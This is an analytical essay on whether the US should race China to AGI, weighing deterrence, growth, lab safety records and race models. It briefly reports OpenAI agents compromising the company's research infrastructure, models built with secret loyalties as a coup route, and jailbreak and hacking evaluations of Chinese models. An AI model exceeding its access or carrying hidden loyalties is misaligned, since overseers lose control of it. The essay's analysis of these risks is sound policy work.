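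The trend is steep, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agent labour for every day of human labour. In October these agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

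That unevenness matters because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents did three-quarters of a lab's research instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, the lab would be only four times as fast. OpenAI expects compute and the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. People there still choose the research priorities. In the six months before the company published its report in September, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

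People still choose what to try next in research, but AI is getting better at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that when Anthropic gave its AI, Claude, difficult decisions from real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has also described a future in which AI builds its own successors and only compute limits the pace.

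A future in which AI does most of the research would favour the country with the most chips. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute reinforces itself, since more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. But this effect could run out, because each advance at the frontier may take more resources than the last, while followers can make the same advance with fewer by learning from the leader. A lot depends on which effect would be stronger in that future, and nobody has measured that yet.

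### Hacking and nuclear deterrence

The clearest example so far of the value of being first comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs than they had in all of 2025. Those bugs were already fixed when a Chinese open-weight model with similar abilities appeared five months later. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

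A few months' lead was therefore useful, and in other hands it could have done serious harm. But breaking into a country's power grid falls far short of controlling its government, particularly if that government has nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that to take this ability away by force, an attacker would have to locate all of its rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.

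*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, considers whether AGI could make this possible. The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest answer. He thinks AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To do so, it would have to provide either a first strike that reliably disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

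A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, which would take thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could never test the whole operation. AI might make submarines much easier to find, but the defender could use decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or station submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai. A perfect missile shield wouldn't remove the threat of retaliation either, because a country that could no longer rely on missiles might use drug smugglers' routes to hide small nuclear bombs in its rival's cities.

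Fearon also doubts that wealth gives a country power over a nuclear state. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it quite well from invasion by any great power. If he is right, neither China nor the United States could simply dictate terms to the other, even with AGI. In Lawfare in March 2025, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib made the related argument that nuclear deterrence matters more to the AGI race than AGI itself.

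Fearon counts superintelligence as AGI, so his argument doesn't assume that AI stays weak. It is more vulnerable on timing, because countermeasures take time to put in place. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against a country that had not yet adapted. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive military lead depends on progress being too fast for the losing country to adapt. But the attacker also needs time to build and install new sensors and weapons. The leader would have to automate its factories as well as its research before it could get far ahead of the defender.

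Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect everything. Fearon writes that the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends heavily on which side will run the greater risk, as in an auction, and that each side will risk most for its own survival. A lead in AI could therefore matter much more in a fight over Taiwan than in one over national survival. China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in a fight over Taiwan. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would be even more exposed.

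Another contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, so a mistaken fear that a rival is about to escape deterrence could provoke an attack. He also suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting that China could copy it and put it to better use.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, simply by growing much faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) works through this possibility and calls its conclusions tentative. Today, if two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AGI could change that, because a country could turn its output into more AI and robots, which would then produce still more output. The bigger economy would grow faster as well as being bigger. Forethought illustrates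 this with the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. If one economy starts twice as large as another, then by the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has not quite doubled. The ratio between them has gone from 2:1 to 11:1. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth down.

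It also leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone had AGI, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks an American lead in AI could raise the country's share above half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar shift would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

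The AI researcher Paul Christiano's related objection, as Grace summarizes it, is that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still tends to progress more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This is a good reason to doubt that one small company could take over the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superpower could. The United States produces a quarter of the world's output, so it would only have to triple its own output to match everyone else's, provided that theirs didn't grow.

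The leading country's technology would probably spread, and Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to its argument that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose American companies have the best AI. They will want to sell its services to German manufacturers, which already have factories and skilled workers. The AI then teaches those workers to build advanced robots, and the robots end up in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that American companies badly want to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks America and its allies would most likely do this by extending their existing export controls on chips.

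Countries that fall behind don't always catch up. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. But China has spent decades catching up quickly by adopting foreign technology, so Mali is a poor guide to whether China would catch up if another country reached AGI first.

All this assumes explosive growth, which most economists don't expect from AGI. A RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045 suggests that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. If it added that much every year for 20 years, an economy would end up about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. A rival that missed out would be much poorer by comparison, but still far from irrelevant.

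### Whether there is a finish line

Anthropic wants America to stay ahead, but warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over model quality, adoption at home, sales abroad and each country's political stability. It considers model quality the most important, but thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It aims for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, while most measurements now show a lead of a few months.

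If the contest has no end, the leader has to keep working to stay ahead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the contest to a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country that reached AGI first but handled the technology badly could fall behind.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread. In 2023 work summarised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they judged it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which a better AI model does not produce by itself. Anthropic disagrees about the speed and says a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. That is plausible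 for hacking, which needs little new equipment, but a drone fleet needs factories and electricity, and China has plenty of both.

### Whether the winner would dominate

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum bring several of these doubts together by imagining AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level AI will defeat any weaker system, even one just a level below. But to defeat a rival at level 15, a country might need to be at level 30. It would then have to build a very large gap in capability and hold it while its rival did everything possible to close it.

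The rival could learn from the leader's models through distillation or steal them outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five would keep out a determined major state. A desperate rival might also turn to sabotage or military attack.

Recursive self-improvement might still give the first country to reach AGI a large lead. Critics reply that very rapid progress also makes loss of control more likely, and that a government that has lost control of its AI cannot use its lead. OpenAI, which is trying to automate its own research, says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

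They also model the choice as a game. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country, first as supporters of racing see it and then adjusted for the two authors' objections.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original values, racing is the better choice for each country whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper lowers the value of a mutual race because it is dangerous, and the value of racing alone because it may not bring domination. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are then worth the same.

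This alone does not favour restraint, because racing is still never worse in the table and is better if the rival races. The case for restraint also needs their claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Taken literally, their numbers favour restraint only if it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. They warn that only the ranking of the numbers matters, so this threshold is only illustrative, but it shows how much their case depends on whether Beijing would respond to American restraint.

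The best reply to their doubts about domination is that automated research could open the gap they think is so hard to open. They wrote in July 2025, before agents could do much of a lab's work unaided. If research became 20 times faster, a follower that copied everything within a month would still be behind by what used to be 20 months of progress. Copying might also become harder. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI does all the research, no human employees will know the secrets and no human spies will be able to join the project. The leader's AI could also find and fix flaws in the leader's security, as Mythos Preview did for Firefox.

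The same comment assumes that it won't be hard to stop AI systems from leaking secrets. A lab that relies on AI to guard its secrets has to be able to trust that AI, and OpenAI's experience suggests that this is hard. In July 2026 the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

The evidence from 2026 makes a large lead in capability more plausible than it was when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, but it does much less to show that such a lead would be decisive. The reported speed-up is still below twofold, people still direct the work, and none of the new results gives a country a way to destroy another's submarines. Falling years behind could still seriously harm the United States through stolen secrets, lost markets and weaker allies, which is enough to support the modest claim that it should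 not stop alone.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about China reaching AGI first. Participants' judgements of the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that does not depend on how much being first is worth. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first.

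## Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one

Someone can accept that reaching AGI first would be very valuable without caring which country does it. The third premise gives two reasons to care. The Chinese Communist Party might use AGI to make its rule permanent and extend its power abroad. Chinese labs might also be less careful than American ones, which would make disaster more likely. These reasons conflict slightly, because careless labs are more likely to lose control of their AI, and the Party would then be less likely to secure a lasting dictatorship.

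### What AI could do for a dictatorship

Dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The government jailed him and other officers led the troops in, but the government would have been in serious trouble if most of its generals had refused.

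In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei writes that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that an autocracy that relied on AI would not have such limits. This contrast is central to his case against authoritarian AI. He worries most about fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI that advises leaders on strategy. An autonomous weapon would fire on a crowd if its owner ordered it to. A surveillance system could break into phones and computers and, unlike the secret police, read every message it collected. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in a critical review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

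Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in north-west China, where security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to control ethnic minorities. It says this allows repression on a scale that people alone could not achieve. China also exports the technology, which according to Anthropic has helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. The Chinese military buys commercial AI too, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with hacking.

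The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that countries which adopt cheap Chinese models will come to depend on them over time. It says this would give Beijing leverage, and would spread security flaws and the Communist Party's ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

Xinjiang is good evidence of what the Party is willing to do. But the Party carried out its repression there with AI far weaker than AGI, so it evidently doesn't need to lead the world in AI to repress its own people. If the United States got the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, the Party could still have the same surveillance tools a year or two later. Amodei accepts that Chinese people are the most likely victims, and an American lead would not by itself do much for them. Chip controls might do more, since reading the messages of 1.4 billion people takes a lot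 of compute. The evidence about repression is therefore a better argument for keeping chips from the Party than for building AGI quickly in America.

People outside China have more reason to care who leads. Supporters of the argument can point to Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies and to China's claim on Taiwan, though a government that is authoritarian at home isn't necessarily a threat to others. They can also point to Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear that a dictatorship with obedient robot soldiers might never end. Dictatorships have been able to change until now. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, for example, officials who disagreed with his policies took over and reversed many of them. AI could protect a regime from coups and revolts, but it is much less clear that it would stop the regime's own leaders from changing course, and how bad a Chinese victory would be depends heavily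 on whether they still could.

### Whether Chinese labs are less careful

Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a US government test of a DeepSeek model from May 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of asking that gets around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

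Newer figures on disclosure are no better. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results published by launch. The percentage is a little misleading. Nine companies can't have released 857 frontier models, so most of these must have been smaller or minor versions, and the companies may have tested some of them privately. Still, nine models with safety results at launch is very few for an industry that has been near the frontier for two years.

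In July 2026, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3's hacking ability and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into simulated networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of the attack. This doesn't show that American safeguards are better, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 was also due for release as an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

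The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence such as testing, safety plans and whistleblower protection, with a maximum possible score of 4.3.

| Company | Country | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
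| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

The American companies scored about 1.8 on average and the Chinese companies about 0.7, which supports the claim that Chinese labs are less careful. But xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, and the difference between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the difference between the national averages. If safety is the reason to prefer an American lead, it matters a great deal which American company is ahead.

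No company got more than a D+ on plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. All three Chinese companies failed this category, as did Meta and xAI. The grades rely mainly on public information, so a low grade may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of safety work. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questions, while Z.ai did and scored slightly higher than either.

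Much of the evidence that Chinese labs are improving comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that evaluates models and advises on AI safety. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that risk scores stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply before falling again. Posts listed in its *AI Safety in China* report that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages and that ByteDance set up a new safety department.

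In November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, an evaluation that DeepSeek had paid for. According to the report, DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and did not review, revise or veto the findings. A company that mainly wanted to hide its risks would probably not have paid for such a test. A few days later, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

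Chinese safety research is growing as well. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But most of the research groups are at universities, so the papers are weak evidence of what companies do before they release a model.

### What Beijing means by safety

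China regulates AI heavily, which seems to count against the charge of carelessness, but its regulators have had priorities other than preventing catastrophe. Its rules on companion chatbots, for example, ban virtual partners for children, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference in July, found that regulators still focused mostly on keeping AI's output within state rules and away from sensitive politics. Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of complying with those rules.

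Loss of control over AI has slowly moved up China's official agenda. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A major state-affiliated think tank later accepted that AGI might escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). By September 2026 the country's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

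Official testing has been less steady. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that included tests for power-seeking. An update a year later reported only on hallucination, where a model makes things up. Jeffrey Ding noted this narrowing in his newsletter and again in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In February 2026 the think tank expanded the benchmark to cover frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

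The same issue describes a new national working group on AI safety standards. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, has called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals are central to its plans for AI, and that some of what the state means by safety would be considered unsafe in freer societies. Stricter rules could therefore weaken one reason to fear a Chinese lead, that the AI might escape control, while strengthening the other, that it would be useful for repression.

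Beijing has also been relaxed about open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open release is worrying if a model can help terrorists, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. But a country that gives away its best models can't keep a monopoly on them. A Chinese lead would look much more like the one Americans fear if Chinese labs stopped publishing their best work, as some have begun to do.

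Some people who spoke to the Asia Society blamed American chip limits for part of the safety gap, saying that labs short of compute have less to spare for testing. Chinese companies want those chips, so they would benefit if this explanation were accepted. But if it is even partly right, a policy meant to prevent a Chinese lead also makes Chinese AI more dangerous.

On the public evidence, the best American labs are clearly more careful than Chinese ones. It is harder to predict how Chinese labs would behave if they were ahead. They can now see what goes wrong with more advanced American models before they build their own, and a Chinese lab in the lead would lose that warning. It would also have more powerful models to worry about, and perhaps more money for safety work. Labs' practices have changed noticeably within a year or so, so the gap in 2026 is a weak guide to the gap when someone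 builds AGI.

### Power in American hands

The argument about human enforcers applies to America too. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and AI could replace many of them.

Forethought's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups describes three ways one could happen. A leader could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems personally loyal to him or her. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, and the government and military might then adopt those models without noticing the loyalties. Or a small group, in a company or a government, could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design new weapons. This third route becomes easier the further one project is ahead of everyone else. A large American lead held by a single well-guarded lab would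 therefore raise the risk of a coup at home, even as it offered more protection against China.

Amodei takes this danger seriously. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, but he puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of other autocracies, and AI companies fourth. Mowshowitz finds it curious that the head of an AI company ranks AI companies so low. He also thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

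Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He considers autonomous weapons a harder case, because a democracy might need them to defend itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about these weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for these and other remedies than for its warnings.

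In 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. The company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse its military in public. Anthropic's refusal is probably the best recent evidence for preferring an American lead, because it shows that people outside the government could still refuse its demands.

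But refusing is less effective when the government can go to another supplier. The institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and have since reversed those policies. A company also may not know what the military does with its AI. When reporters asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against Iran, he said he did not know how Anthropic's system had been used. He added that its use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

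Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that the United States has courts, elections, a free press and several competing AI companies, while China's government can override nearly all of its critics. These differences are large, but Mowshowitz doubts that democracy would survive AGI by default. Ordinary people have had bargaining power because governments needed them to run the economy and fight wars, and AGI could make them unnecessary for both. If he is right, American institutions are a good reason to expect restraint in the early years of AGI but a weaker one later. Some of their protection would also depend on limits that Congress and the courts had not yet set.

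### How the choice looks from other countries

In June 2026 Anthropic had to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models, because the US Commerce Department had issued an order under its export powers, according to X-Risk Daily (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to a new OpenAI model. Washington cited national security, and Mythos had proved able to find serious flaws in almost any major operating system. But foreign companies that relied on Fable 5, in Germany or Brazil for example, learned that Washington could cut off their access with little warning.

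China has tried to benefit from such worries. In July, Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which DigiChina's *Forum* describes as a crucial venue for Beijing to promote an alternative model for developing AI around the world. A Brazilian company can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, where Beijing can't switch it off. But Beijing can still stop the release of new models, and CNAS would add that the company's model may contain security flaws and Chinese censorship.

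An American ally such as Japan has strong reasons to prefer an American lead, since it relies on the United States for its defence. A country with no such ties might prefer that neither side got far ahead, so that it could bargain with both. The third premise leaves out this possibility because it covers only a Chinese lead and an American one. A close contest would be dangerous too, especially if it led both sides to take less care over safety, but it would give third countries more influence than a monopoly by either side would.

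### How much worse it would have to be

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this comparison. Suppose an American success is worth 1, a Chinese success is worth v, and a disaster such as human extinction is worth 0. If the United States races, the chance of disaster is 20%, and China has a 10% chance of being first if there is no disaster. If the United States goes slower, the chance of disaster falls to 10% because there is more time for safety work, but China's chance of being first if there is no disaster rises to 30%.

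| Outcome | Value | Chance if America races | Chance if it goes slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| American success | 1 | 72% | 63% |
| Chinese success | v | 8% | 27% |

The chance of an American success if America races is 90% of the remaining 80%, which is 72%. Multiplying each outcome's value by its chance and adding up the results shows that racing is better when

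$$0.72 + 0.08v > 0.63 + 0.27v$$

which means that v has to be below 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47.

Racing makes a Chinese success 19 percentage points less likely, an American success nine points more likely, and disaster ten points more likely. It therefore makes sense only if a Chinese success would be worse than a gamble that is slightly more likely to end in disaster than in an American success.

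Many people who would much prefer an American success would still not accept that gamble. Someone who values a Chinese success at 0.8 thinks it would be a serious loss, but should still go slower, since racing scores 0.78 and going slower scores 0.85. Someone who expects a permanent and brutal dictatorship might put v at 0.2, in which case racing scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.68. Anyone who thinks such a dictatorship would be worse than extinction would give v a negative value, and racing would lead by more. Calling a Chinese lead "far worse" doesn't settle the matter, because 0.2, 0.4 and, some would say, 0.6 are all far worse than 1.

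Other disputes about this premise can be added to the example. It gives both countries the same chance of disaster, but Chinese labs may be less careful. If a Chinese lead would add a further 25% chance of disaster, a Chinese success worth 0.8 would count as only 0.6. Going slower would still be better, but by less. The possibility of a coup in America strengthens the case for going slower. If it lowered the average value of an American success from 1 to 0.8, v would have to be below 0.38 for racing to be better. A Brazilian who distrusted both countries might value their successes almost equally, and would then want both to slow down.

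The case against America stopping alone works with a much weaker version of the third premise. Suppose America stopped for good, China was certain to be first, and the chance of disaster was 10%, the same as if America had gone slower. Stopping would then be worth 0.9v, which is less than the value of going slower whenever v is below 1. On these numbers, anyone who thinks a Chinese success would be even slightly worse than an American one has a reason to oppose America stopping alone.

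The result is just as sensitive to how dangerous racing is. If racing carried a 15% chance of disaster instead of 20%, it would be better whenever v was below 0.73. At 30%, racing would be better only if a Chinese success were worse than the disaster.

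## How racing could cause accidents and war

The fourth premise is that racing reduces safety by an acceptable amount, but the size of that reduction was only an assumption in the calculations about American and Chinese success. Game theorists have tried to work out why a race might make disaster more likely and when a country would do better to hold back. A race could also lead to war between the United States and China before either has built anything decisive.

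### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

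Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will therefore undercut the leader only if

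$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e)$$

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, it can afford safety of only 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If enmity is 0.5, it can afford 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

| Lead | Safety at e = 1 | Safety at e = 0.5 | Safety at e = 0.25 |
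| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Both camps can cite this result. A larger lead increases safety at every level of enmity, which is why Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a lead that America could partly "cash in". Reducing enmity also increases safety, and halving it helps as much as doubling the lead.

The paper gives every team the same enmity, but in the two-team case only the follower's matters, because the leader is trying to avoid being undercut. If America is ahead, its safety depends on how much Beijing would mind an American success. A policy that widens the lead but makes Beijing more afraid of losing can therefore leave safety unchanged. For example, if chip controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would stay at 0.4.

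The model also takes the lead as given, whereas a real country has to win and keep it. A country that gets further ahead through better security or more chips can use the extra lead to work on safety, but one that gets ahead by skipping tests has already given up some of the safety it hoped to gain.

### Whether it helps to know where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, where a higher μ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

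| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

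This result may not count against the United States and China telling each other more about their AI, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has got ahead of safety. Both firms race when the danger is low, either racing or restraint is possible when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high.

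In this second model, information about a rival's progress helps. If firms can hide new AI systems for a while, one that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Knowing a rival's position therefore seems useful when both sides are trying to hold back, though dangerous when they have no way to agree.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results about firms might also apply to the United States and China. Even when the firms show restraint, the one behind races until it catches up. Only the leader decides when to pause, because only the most capable models add to the danger. An American official might reasonably complain that such restraint would let China catch up.

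The 2013 model does not account for teams being unsure about capabilities and safety levels, or disliking some rivals more than others, as the paper acknowledges. It also leaves out theft, war and the sharing of safety research. Leaving out sharing probably makes the model too pessimistic, since a rival can adopt a safety method much more easily than it can develop one. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because it did not want a rival to lose control of its weapons. Similarly, neither the United States nor China has an interest in the other losing control of its AI.

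### When a country would choose to race

The teams in that model have already entered the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, examines whether two countries would enter it at all. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by giving less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B. If either speeds up, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

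If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the careful country is first with a lower probability, x. Speeding up alone is then worthwhile if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by improving its chance of being first. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2, so the result depends on whether c is above or below 2. The table shows what a country can expect with a low cost of 1 and a high cost of 3.

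| Country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival speeds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 6 | 3 if c = 1; 1 if c = 3 |
| Speed up | 7 if c = 1; 5 if c = 3 | 5 if c = 1; 3 if c = 3 |

With the low cost, each country does better by speeding up, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With the high cost, neither country gains by racing if the other holds back. But if each expects the other to race, both will still race and get 3 each instead of 6.

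The condition shows why the argument's second premise matters so much to its fourth. If being first brings a huge and lasting advantage, A − B is large, and a country will accept a lot of danger for a better chance of winning. If AGI spreads quickly, A − B is small, and a country will accept less danger. Copying also weakens the incentive to race, because a country gains little by speeding up if its rival can speed up with it.

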